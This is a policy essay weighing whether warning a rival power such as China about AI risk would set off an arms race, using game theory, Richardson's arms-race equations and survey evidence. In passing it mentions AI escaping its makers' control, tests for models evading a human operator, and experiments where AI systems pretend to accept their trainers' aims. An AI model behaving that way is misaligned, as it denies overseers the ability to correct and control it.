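# Would engaging a rival power on AI risk set off an arms race? The escalation objection and the case for cooperation

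## What the two objections claim

Engagement on AI risk means any deliberate contact with a rival power about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, from a private warning to a proposed treaty. Governments, or experts with no official standing, may consider it when they believe that advanced AI endangers everyone, including the rival's citizens. The gravest danger under discussion is loss of control over superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly every intellectual task. A system that escaped its makers would harm the rival as well as the country that built it, so *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats loss of control as a public cost. The basic reason for talking to a rival is that a state cannot protect itself from the rival's carelessness by being careful at home.

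The first objection, the escalation objection, is that engaging a rival power on AI risk would make the rival speed up its AI effort and so start or worsen a race. The second, the infeasibility view, is that rivals will not make, or will not keep, meaningful agreements on AI. Racing here means developing AI as fast as possible and accepting less safety in order to be first. Restraint means deliberately developing AI more slowly or more carefully than a state would if only speed mattered.

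The United States and China are the main case. Sheehan points out in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that they build the world's most advanced AI systems and that each regards AI as critical to its contest with the other. The two governments now hold official talks on AI, after agreeing in September 2026 to what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

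### Forms of engagement

The lightest form of engagement is a private warning, in which a scientist speaks to a colleague abroad or an ambassador hands over an assessment, and nobody promises anything. Track 2 dialogue is more regular, and brings together experts who do not formally represent their governments, usually from universities, companies and civil-society groups, to compare what they know. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, considers such meetings valuable but no substitute for Track 1 talks, which are between officials. Those talks can be slow. While Sullivan was US national security adviser, from 2021 to 2025, a simple joint statement with China that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate.

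An incident channel is an agreed line through which governments alert each other to serious AI accidents or attacks. Washington and Beijing have agreed to create one, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Governments can set up such a channel without agreeing on how fast anyone should build AI. They would use it in a crisis, when one side needs to know whether a strange event was an accident.

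Governments or laboratories can also exchange safety methods, by showing each other how they test a model before release or how they keep it from doing harm. Sheehan would start with tests for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading a human operator. He admits that in some areas, working out how to test for a capability is very close to working out how to build it. He therefore weighs how much a technique improves safety against how much it improves capability. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it.

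The most demanding form is a treaty to slow or halt development. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, suggests what such a treaty might contain. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it.

Forms of engagement differ in what they require of the rival. A private warning can succeed even if the rival never answers, provided the rival then takes more care. A treaty requires both sides to slow down, and fails if either cheats. An objection that is decisive against a treaty may therefore be irrelevant to an incident channel.

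### The escalation objection

The worry about provoking a race shaped the early AI safety field. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, people in the field hoped to work as quietly as possible to keep technology companies from building a deadly machine, because public or political attention might set off a race to superintelligence. The escalation objection applies the same argument to engaging a rival power.

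1. The rival hears the message, and the message reaches people who can move money, computer chips and researchers.
2. Those people believe it. They do not dismiss it as science fiction or as a trick to slow them down.
3. They conclude that advanced AI brings power, and this conclusion weighs more with them than the danger does.
4. The rival has capacity to spare, so it could put more into AI than it does now.
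5. It uses that capacity, and develops AI faster than it would have done without the message.
6. The first state notices and speeds up in turn.
7. Under this pressure both sides cut back on safety, and a catastrophe becomes more likely than if nobody had spoken.

The escalation argument holds only if every step is true, and each step must be compared with what would have happened without the warning. If a rival was already going to double its spending next year, the warning did not cause that increase.

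The escalation objection depends heavily on the idea that warning a rival about the danger of AI also alerts it to AI's power. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) doesn't make this objection, but it supplies the logic for it. The paper examines the case for an American crash programme to build superintelligence, and observes that this case presumes states know superintelligence could give them a military advantage decisive enough to overcome even a nuclear deterrent. A state without that knowledge would have no motive to race, so an objector can argue that whoever informs the state supplies the motive. But the paper also argues that a state that fully understood the situation would see how dangerous the race is and would prefer that nobody ran it. If that is right, the worry is a rival that understands how powerful superintelligence could be without understanding how dangerous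 it is.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *agi and mainstream culture* makes the related reply that campaigners mostly spread awareness of the risk, not of the capability, and that nobody knows whether awareness among top politicians would lead to an arms race or to cooperation. The outcome is indeed uncertain, but the distinction between risk and capability is less convincing, because warning that a machine might overpower humanity also tells people that it would be very powerful.

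The wording of a message may matter as much as the decision to send it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find little sign in China's public words and conduct that it is racing to superintelligence, but they think it may feel compelled to if the American story of a race takes hold. This supports the escalation objection's claim that a rival can react to what it hears, but they are worried about talk of winning. They want the United States to share its solutions to the alignment problem, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its designers intend, partly to signal that it does not want a race.

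*A Race to Extinction*, in the Harvard International Review, offers the "missile gap" of the late 1950s as a parallel for the later steps, in which each side reacts to the other. American policymakers feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles and expanded their own programme, although the United States was in the lead. The episode is good evidence that a mistaken belief about a rival can drive a build-up, but it gives no reason to think that a warning about a shared danger produces such a belief.

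The objection also has a moderate and an extreme version. In the moderate version, the rival speeds up once and then settles at a higher level of effort, which would be bad but limited. In the extreme version, runaway escalation, each side reacts so strongly to the other that effort keeps rising. The seven premises are enough to support the moderate version, but the extreme version needs a further claim about how strongly each side reacts.

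### The infeasibility view

The other objection starts from the rival's incentives, not from what it learns.

1. Each state expects to do better by racing, whatever the other does.
2. Each therefore has a reason to break a promise of restraint, and knows that the other has one too.
3. Neither can check well enough what the other is building.
4. No authority above them can enforce the promise, and a state that discovers a breach may already have lost the race.
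5. So the two will refuse any agreement that costs them speed, or will sign it and cheat.
6. Engagement short of such an agreement does not change what either side builds.

If all six hold, engagement achieves nothing that matters. Roussel and colleagues, who reject this view, report that most criticism of a moratorium on superintelligence takes roughly this form. They cite the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which pointed to Alibaba chief executive Eddie Wu's roadmap towards superintelligence, with investments of more than $53 billion, and concluded that a unilateral American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. That may well be true, but a pause that both sides keep is a different proposal.

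Critics of the infeasibility view dispute different parts of it. Katzke and Futerman deny that racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. Sheehan agrees that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably out of reach for now, and he considers trust between the two powers neither realistic nor necessary, but he thinks lesser contact can still make a difference. He argues that leaders will assume the worst if they have no information about the other side's safety work, and that a serious technical conversation often makes clear whether the other side has thought about a risk. He expects each country to act on safety for its own reasons and talks to make both better at it.

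Much also depends on the words "that matter". In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That same week, Trump told a summit of Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). A proponent of the infeasibility view can welcome the military pledge and still point out that neither country has slowed its AI development.

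Engagement would be harmful according to the escalation objection and useless according to the infeasibility objection. Answering one objection does not answer the other. If the rival's leaders already know how powerful AI could become, they would learn nothing from a warning, which removes the harm but gives no reason to expect an agreement. If engineers find a reliable way to monitor large data centres, a treaty becomes more plausible, but the opening conversation could still alarm a government that had paid little attention to AI until then. The two objections are also in tension, since a rival already bent on racing is hard to provoke.

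### Three models of the rivalry

Both objections rest on ideas from the study of arms races, which three small tables illustrate. The numbers in the tables are invented, and higher numbers are better.

In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes to feel safe make another feel less safe, even if neither wants a conflict. Suppose state A expands its AI programme only to avoid falling behind. State B can see the expansion but not the motive, and must decide whether to hold its own effort steady or speed up. The table gives B's payoff.

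| | A wants only safety | A wants dominance |
|---|---|---|
| B holds steady | 3 | 0 |
| B speeds up | 2 | 1 |

If B knew that A wanted only safety, it would keep its current pace. But B has to guess, and with these numbers it speeds up once it thinks A is more likely to want dominance than safety. A then sees B's programme grow and has to guess at B's motive in turn. The escalation objection draws on this mechanism. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that existing measurements of its capabilities are poor, which makes wrong guesses more likely.

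A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does, but both prefer joint restraint to a joint race. The next two tables list A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The infeasibility view assumes the following game between two powers, A and B. If B holds back, A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Better information about the other side's plans does not help, because each does better by racing whatever the other does.

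In a trust game, also called a stag hunt or assurance game, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only the 3 and the 4 have changed places, so winning the race alone is now worth less than neither side racing. This produces two stable outcomes, joint restraint and a joint race, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. With these payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. If joint restraint were worth 10 instead of 4, any chance above one in eight that B would hold back would be enough. Katzke and Futerman rely on this effect when they argue that verification, or checking that the other side is keeping an agreement, could suffice even if it were far from perfect.

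They think superintelligence is a trust game because a race risks war, loss of control and a dangerous concentration of power inside the winning state. Distrust can still prevent cooperation. In their example, a government sees a 10 percent risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad as losing control. The government therefore builds, but it would have no reason to do so if it were confident that China would hold back too.

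Which game the two powers are in depends partly on how bad they think loss of control would be. Roussel and colleagues explore this in a model, not yet peer reviewed, in which two states each choose to pause or to race. They assume, based on expert surveys, that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level and rate the harm from a catastrophe as low, both race. If they rate it higher, they are in the trust game, and if they rate it very high, both prefer to pause. Under some conditions, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. The researchers concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

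In such a model, leaders act on the risks and rewards they perceive, and a warning can change both perceptions. It moves a rival towards the trust game if it makes the rival more afraid of losing control, but towards the race if it convinces the rival that the winner takes everything.

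## How a warning could make a rival try harder

A warning about AI can change what a rival's leaders believe about whether anyone can build the technology, how much the winner would gain, how dangerous it is to everyone including the winner, and what the side giving the warning intends.

### Four beliefs

Officials who regard superintelligence as a fantasy have no reason to spend money on it. Anyone warning them must first overcome that disbelief, usually by citing experts. Rendall and colleagues, for example, cite a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and others, in which 2,778 experts gave AI a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Figures like this make the danger seem urgent, but they also make the technology look like a sensible investment, so a warning that makes superintelligence believable leads officials to put more effort into building it.

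Rivals also usually try harder when the prize is bigger. A government can tolerate coming second if the winner only gets a somewhat richer economy, but lasting military supremacy for a rival would be a disaster, and the government will make greater sacrifices and take greater risks to avoid it.

Belief in the danger makes a state try less hard to build the system, as long as the danger falls on whoever builds it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), as Katzke and Futerman do, that states which understand this danger have a strong reason not to race. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that handles most intellectual tasks at least as well as very capable people. But even a frightened government may hurry to build first unless it expects others to hold back, as in Katzke and Futerman's example.

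Whether a warning leads a rival to hold back depends on what the rival thinks the warner intends. The rival may be willing to hold back if the warner seems to want to avoid a catastrophe and to be ready to hold back too, but if the warner seems to be racing, the rival may fear that restraint would make it lose.

### Attention hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) explains why public facts can still do harm. This answers one reply to the escalation objection, which is that a warning reveals nothing because companies advertise their plans and researchers publish their results. The paper defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. In an attention hazard, drawing attention to a particularly potent idea or piece of data increases the risk, even if it is already "known". Bostrom's reason is that an adversary has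 countless ways of doing harm and must search for the best one, so anyone who points to a good one shortens the search.

A government deciding which research to fund has a similar problem. Fusion, quantum computing, gene editing and AI all have a published literature and enthusiastic advocates. If a foreign ambassador warns that one of them might end civilisation, officials will look harder at that one. They will also notice that well-informed people abroad take the possibility seriously. Bostrom calls this a signalling hazard, because the risk comes from what a message reveals about its sender.

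Washington and Beijing are already paying attention to superintelligence and have agreed to hold official talks about it, so a general warning from one would now tell the other little. A detailed warning could still tell it something new. Rendall and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. Warning a rival that this loop is the most dangerous step also tells it where the fastest progress may lie. Bostrom gives a similar example, in which defenders who concentrate on viral attacks signal to an adversary that viruses are promising weapons.

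Silence also has risks. Bostrom observes that clumsy attempts to suppress a subject often backfire, because an adversary who discovers the secrecy may infer that the idea is valuable. And a state that keeps building in silence will eventually show everyone that the technology works. Gwern uses this point in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* against people who want America to race. If the United States built AGI and showed it off, other countries would know that it was possible and could borrow, steal or imitate the method. A working system would be much better evidence than a warning, so anyone who worries about giving rivals ideas should worry about racing at least as much as about talking.

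### Reading the warning as a trick

If American officials warn China's leaders that superintelligence could escape everyone's control, the leaders may suspect a trick. They know the United States would benefit if China slowed down, whether or not the danger is real.

How much a rival should learn from the warning depends on how often an insincere government would send the same one. Suppose a ministry in Beijing thinks there is a 20 percent chance that American officials really fear losing control of AI, and assume that officials with this fear would always send a warning. If officials without the fear would always send one too, the ministry's estimate should stay at 20 percent. But if the warning also committed the sender to slowing down, and officials without the fear would therefore send it only a quarter of the time, the estimate should rise to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), or 50 percent.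 These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a warning is unpersuasive when it doesn't commit its sender to anything.

A state that wants to keep its lead has a reason to exaggerate the danger of AI to a rival. It has much less reason to exaggerate AI's power, because that would encourage the rival to compete. A suspicious rival can therefore dismiss the danger and still believe in the power, so the warning could encourage it to build AI without persuading it to be careful. This is a serious point in favour of the escalation objection.

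Still, a government that thinks the warning is a trick may just ignore it. To speed up, it also has to conclude something else, perhaps that the Americans fear losing their lead, or that they are close to a breakthrough and want to keep it for themselves.

Other American words and actions make such conclusions more plausible. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, who wrote in August 2026 about the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". An official in Beijing who has read that has good reason to be suspicious of an American plea for caution. American limits on selling advanced chips to China invite the same suspicion. Larks (2024), in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*, reposts a debate about the views of the physicist Steve Hsu, who had recently visited China. Hsu reported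 that many people there thought the chip war had only helped Chinese companies, and he argued that the controls had forced the Chinese chip industry to coordinate. These are one traveller's impressions, but they suggest that attempts to hold a rival back can make it try harder even without a warning.

A suspicious government could also turn against safety research. One contributor to an effective altruism forum imagined a big American foundation naively sending millions of dollars to AI safety groups at Chinese universities and to new Chinese think tanks. The writer thought Beijing would probably see this as a foreign influence operation aimed at a national priority, and might crack down on "Western-style" AI safety altogether. China would then lose people who urge caution, even if it did not spend more on AI.

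The writer wants safety ideas to arise independently in China, and sees Track 2 dialogue as one approach that is less likely to backfire. Another is to change how Americans talk about AI, because Chinese thinking on the subject partly follows Western thinking, and a loudly announced American "Manhattan Project" would teach China's leaders to see AI the same way. The writer also recommends experiments that show AI systems misbehaving, for instance by pretending to accept their trainers' aims. The crackdown is a guess, but the advice about experiments is good even if the guess is wrong. Chinese scientists can repeat the experiments, so the results may persuade people who assume the Americans are lying.

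### Two messages compared

The same speech about superintelligence could easily include both "whoever builds it first will dominate" and "nobody yet knows how to control it", but these claims affect the four beliefs differently.

The warning "whoever builds it first will dominate" presents losing as the only danger. "Whoever" implies that anyone could win, including the listener, which encourages them to compete. "Builds it" assumes that it can be built. "First" makes speed decisive and implies that second place is worth little. "Will" removes any doubt, and "dominate" makes the prize as large as possible.

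A speaker who warns that "nobody yet knows how to control it" admits a weakness, because "nobody" includes the speaker. "Yet" implies that more time would help, but a confident listener may take it as a challenge to find the answer first. "Knows how" implies that the obstacle is a lack of knowledge, which two countries could work together to fill. "Control" implies that the danger lies with whoever builds the system, but it also suggests that the system is powerful enough to need controlling.

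| Belief | "Whoever builds it first will dominate" | "Nobody yet knows how to control it" |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone build it? | Yes: more effort | Probably: somewhat more effort |
| How much would the winner gain? | Everything: much more effort | Perhaps little, if the winner cannot control it: less effort |
| How dangerous is it to everyone? | Dangerous to the losers: more effort | Dangerous to the winner too: less effort |
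| What does the warner intend? | To win: more effort | To avoid a catastrophe, or to delay a rival: less effort or more |

Warning a rival that superintelligence would let its owner dominate encourages the rival to try harder through every belief the warning affects. A warning that nobody can control superintelligence mostly discourages effort, unless the rival suspects a trick. The government giving that warning can make suspicion less likely by acting as if it were true. It will struggle to convince anyone if it then funds a crash programme to build superintelligence.

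### Race talk that the rival overhears

Much of what a rival hears about AI is meant for a domestic audience. American politicians and executives talk about beating China because they want to persuade voters, legislators and investors. Such talk can be more convincing than a diplomatic warning. A Chinese analyst may suspect that an ambassador's message is a trick, but is less likely to think that an American commission wrote to Congress to fool Beijing.

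One example is the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on what trade with China means for national security. All 12 members approved the report, which they sent to Congress on 19 November 2024. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress should fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted multiyear government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and it wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating so that the project would receive national priority. The recommendation does not address how anyone would control the result. A foreign reader would find in it both the message about dominating and a proposal to fund the attempt.

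The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had not shown that China was in such a race. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was, but Lovely found that the 793-page report mentions AGI only where it recommends that the United States race to build it. He also pointed out technical mistakes, such as references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3". He added that China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the size of the industry, which looked to him like ordinary industrial ambition.

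Lovely's criticism is strong but not conclusive. The Chinese plan was seven years old by then, and Beijing could have changed its mind without announcing it. The commission had also received classified briefings, and it told Congress in its letter that some of what it learned could go into a classified annex, so the missing evidence may exist. But readers in Beijing could not see an annex either. They saw an official American body recommend a race without publishing any evidence that China was running one.

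Similar talk has continued from Trump, whose slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", quoted by Rendall and colleagues, is almost word for word the message about dominating. Rivalry over AI concerns both parties, as Pew Research Center (2026) notes that Joe Biden also stressed the need to keep the technology away from adversaries like China.

Some of this talk may have grown out of concern about AGI itself. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how important members of the Biden administration became worried about AGI after ChatGPT's release. Policy circles took up the ideas that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever got there first. Combined with the existing story of a race with China, these ideas led to a strategy of stopping China from getting there first. If this account is right, it supports the escalation objection,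 because it shows a government learning about AGI and concluding that it had to win. However, that government was the American one, and it did not get the idea from a rival's warning.

Several writers think talk of a race helps create one. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argues that an us-versus-them story wins government support at home but also gives China an incentive to join in. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks the language of a race is changing how officials, companies and the public in both countries see the relationship, and risks deepening their mistrust. In an anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026), the war historian Lawrence Freedman shows how domestic pressures can keep states locked in competition as much as real geopolitical need can.

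Freedman's point weakens the case for staying silent. If politicians talk about a race for domestic reasons, they will keep doing so whether or not anyone warns China. When a government withholds a careful private warning for fear of starting a race, its rival will still learn about superintelligence, but from much less careful speakers.

### Experiments on race framing

There seems to be no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that randomly gave people either a race message or a risk warning and then measured their support for racing. The closest is older, and comes from GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a January 2019 report on American public opinion. All the respondents first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

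- An official of the National Security Council said that America should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- The third article gave the same warning about war, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if that risked a worse arms race, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. The Musk article reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent. The other two articles had little effect.

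This result is weak evidence against the idea that warnings make people want to race. The Hawking article also warned of a catastrophic war and had no clear effect, so the messenger or the wording may matter more than the warning. The article about staying ahead may have had little effect because everyone had already read about an arms race. Many respondents also saw no conflict between the two policies, and answers to the two questions were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

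Newer experiments have tested parts of the question in China. In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025) reminded a random selection of Chinese internet users of either the AI competition with the United States or American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. The reminders made people more willing to share personal data with private companies, especially men and people with a college education, and the researchers think nationalism is probably the reason. This is direct evidence that reminders of the rivalry can make Chinese citizens more willing to help their own side, although sharing data is a much smaller step than supporting a reckless race. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) reports that American protectionism lowered Chinese citizens' support for trade, partly because they wanted to retaliate,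 and that parallel experiments on technology cooperation gave the same result. Neither project tested a warning about a shared danger.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on wargames at RAND, an American research organisation, in which participants advised the US government during an AGI crisis. In the scenario, according to Girven, China announces a $200 billion project to reach AGI within twelve months, while an American company claims to have reached it already. Participants who thought that AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. This is some evidence that believing in such an advantage makes people favour aggressive policies. However, participants were not randomly assigned this belief, and people who already favour aggressive policies may find it easier to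 believe in a first-mover advantage.

Imagining a vivid danger can have mixed effects. The pilot study *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* recruited 42 people from a Telegram channel for LessWrong readers. About half of them first imagined being the US president as China prepared to hand control of its military to a rapidly self-improving AI. This group's average estimate of the chance of a mutual pause in AI development within the next 100 years was 19 percent, compared with 13 percent in the control group. For mutual inspections, the averages were 28 percent and 23 percent. Yet 38 percent of those who imagined the crisis authorised an immediate military strike on China. In two other small experiments, with 39 and 40 Americans, neither a similar crisis scenario nor an exercise about whom to trust with superintelligence significantly changed attitudes to cooperation.

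Ordinary surveys suggest that it matters what people know about AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that, among 2,000 Americans, those more familiar with AI applications attached more importance to American leadership but were no more worried about China taking the lead. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers seven countries including China and the United States, people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulating it. These results fit the view that knowing what AI can do encourages competition while fearing it encourages restraint, but correlations cannot show whether people's beliefs about AI came before their policy views. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority of American voters, when asked to choose in April 2026,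 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. But the few officials who decide whether to race may respond to a warning quite differently from voters.

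## When each side's reaction feeds the other's, and when talks dampen it

If a warning does persuade a rival's leaders to invest more in AI, the harm depends on how strongly each side then reacts to the other. Escalation runs away only if these reactions never die down. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson devised a pair of equations that show when they die down.

### Richardson's equations

Richardson's model follows two countries, A and B, whose levels of arms are x and y. For AI, x and y could be each country's yearly spending on advanced systems. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the equations as:

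dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which A's and B's efforts change over time. On the right are three kinds of term:

- The reaction coefficients, k and l, measure how much each country steps up its effort for each unit of the other's. A reacts to B with strength k, and B reacts to A with strength l.
- The brakes, a and b, measure how much a country's own level of effort slows its further growth. Richardson called this fatigue.
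- The constants g and h are what each country would add even if the other did nothing. Richardson called them grievances, but for AI "ambition" is a better word, since a government may want the technology for growth or prestige.

Effort stops changing when both rates are zero, so that ax = ky + g and by = lx + h. Solving these two equations gives the levels at which the countries settle:

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

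y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl)

If both countries have some ambition, these levels are positive only when ab is greater than kl. To see why, suppose A permanently adds one unit of effort. B eventually adds l/b units in response, which leads A to add another kl/(ab) units. Each round of responses is smaller than the last if kl/(ab) is less than one, so the total is limited, but if it is more than one, the rounds get larger and effort grows without end.

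The table gives some invented numbers, with both brakes set at 1.

| Reactions (k and l) | A's ambition (g) | B's ambition (h) | A settles at | B settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 1 | never | never |

In the second row, a warning has made B more ambitious and changed nothing else. B's effort rises by two thirds of a unit and A's by one third, and then both stop rising. A warning that only adds ambition therefore raises effort but cannot cause runaway escalation, however much ambition it adds. Runaway escalation requires stronger reactions or weaker brakes.

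A defender of the escalation objection has two good replies. First, a limited increase can still be large. If the reactions were already 0.9, the same extra ambition would raise the two countries' combined effort from 20 to 25, five units instead of one. Second, a warning can also strengthen the reactions. If B's leaders come to believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate, every sign of American progress alarms them more, and l rises along with h.

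Early in a build-up, it would also be hard to tell which kind of race was under way. Suppose both countries start at 2 and time is measured in years. After one year, each would be at about 2.8 if the reactions were 0.9, and at about 3.3 if they were 1.1. After ten years the figures would be 7 and 23, a clear difference, but the build-up would already be well advanced.

But whether a race runs away depends only on the product of the two reactions, so one country can prevent it by reacting weakly enough. If A's reaction were 1.5 but B's only 0.5, the product would be 0.75 and effort would still settle. A government that fears talks will set off a spiral can reduce the danger by reacting less to what the rival does next.

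An arms race is harder to stabilize when more countries are involved. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even if each pair would be stable alone. Suppose each country reacts to each of the others with a strength of 0.6. Any two would settle, since 0.6 × 0.6 is well below 1. But with three, each country faces two rivals, so its combined reaction is 1.2, which exceeds its brake of 1. The same could be true of AI if companies within one country react to each other as well as to foreign competitors.

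### What slows an AI build-up

Richardson left the braking terms vague, and Smith lists three readings of them: exhaustion from spending, the speed at which a country approaches a level it has already chosen, and bureaucratic inertia. In AI, the obvious brakes are chips, electricity, money and talent. A country that already buys most of the advanced chips it can get will struggle to double its purchases. New data centres need power stations and grid connections, which take years to build, and few people know how to train the largest models.

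Fatigue grows steadily with effort, but some of these brakes, such as the supply of chips in a given year, are closer to a fixed limit, which stops growth no matter how strongly the two sides react to each other. In practice, runaway escalation would mean that both countries race as fast as their chips and electricity allow and speed up whenever new factories open, which would still alarm anyone worried about safety.

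Money may limit AI development less than it limits weapons building. A missile earns nothing, but a company can sell access to an AI system and spend the proceeds on the next one. If AI systems start doing much of the research that improves AI, more effort could also make further effort easier, and the shortage of talent would matter less. Smith cites a 1999 paper by Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator, who argued that military technologies with increasing returns should mean the end of Richardson's approach. Such technologies can produce several stable levels of arms, and arms control might move two countries from a high level to a low one. Increasing returns therefore make a warning more dangerous, because a small push could move both sides to the high level, but they also make a successful agreement more valuable.

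### How well the model fits real arms races

Richardson tested his equations on the military spending of the two European alliances before 1914. He assumed that the reaction coefficient and the brake were the same for both alliances, so that plotting the yearly increase in their combined spending against the level of that spending should give a straight line. Four yearly increases fitted such a line well, and its slope implied that the reaction coefficient exceeded the brake by about 0.73 a year, which would mean a runaway arms race. But four points are very few, and as Smith explains, spending can also grow exponentially for purely internal reasons, such as the influence of arms manufacturers, or because both sides are reacting to someone else.

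Later studies had more data but did not do much better, and according to Smith, most surveys find only limited evidence of stable equations of Richardson's type. In one of the better cases, India and Pakistan, military spending from 1962 to 1997 looked more like a steady process of action and reaction, but the pattern seems to have broken down after 1997, at about the time both countries became nuclear powers. Estimates also change with the measure of spending, the exchange rate and the other variables included, so researchers can keep adjusting the equations until the results match what they already believed.

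Some scholars reject the idea of action and reaction. Smith quotes Dieter Senghaas, who called it "at least highly dubious, if not completely false" and thought that countries arm mainly for domestic reasons. If the same is true of AI, American and Chinese spending could rise together because companies in both countries expect profits, with neither government reacting much to the other. A warning would then do little harm, because there would be no strong reactions for it to intensify.

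Putting American and Chinese budgets into these equations would therefore not produce a reliable forecast, but the equations do make the escalation objection more precise. Someone who predicts runaway escalation has to claim that the two countries' reactions are stronger than their brakes, or that a warning would make them so. The historical record gives little reason to assume either.

### The spiral and deterrence models

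Richardson assumed that a country builds up its arms when its rival does and cuts them when its rival does. The political scientist Robert Jervis spent much of his career studying when that is true. His *War and Misperception* (1988) contrasts two models of how conflicts start. In the spiral model, which he associates with the First World War, two states exaggerate each other's hostility although they could settle their differences. Each relies on threats, which confirm the other's fears. In the deterrence model, which he associates with the Second World War, an aggressive state underestimates how willing others are to fight, and their offers of compromise reinforce that mistake.

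Whether a conciliatory gesture helps or backfires depends on which of the two models applies. Suppose the United States delays its largest training run by six months and invites China to do likewise. If the spiral model applies, Chinese leaders were racing mainly because they feared an American lead, so the delay reassures them and they can slow down. If the deterrence model applies, they conclude that the Americans are frightened or short of money, use the six months to catch up, and then demand an end to chip controls as a condition of further talks. They may also stop taking American threats seriously, which would make a later confrontation more likely.

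In Richardson's terms, the deterrence model says that B's reaction to A, l, can be negative: B does more when A holds back and less when A is strong. But if l is negative and A's reaction to B, k, is positive, their product is negative and the race always settles. So one can't consistently claim both that toughness makes China back down and that the two countries are close to runaway escalation. A hawk's fear that engagement will be exploited and a dove's fear of a spiral rest on different views of how China reacts.

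MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017), a handout for an American foreign policy course, suggests how to tell which model applies. Concessions are riskier if the other state is an aggressor and knows it, because it will assume others know it too and will take any concession as weakness. They are also riskier if the state is strong, since it is more likely to think its threats have worked, or if its demands are illegitimate, since giving in sets a wider precedent. The risk is also greater if the concession makes the other side more able to take what it wants next.

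This last condition is the easiest to apply to AI. Advanced chips add directly to a rival's ability to race, so handing them over could be a serious mistake if the rival is aggressive. An incident channel adds almost nothing to that ability, and a test that detects dangerous behaviour in a model falls somewhere in between.

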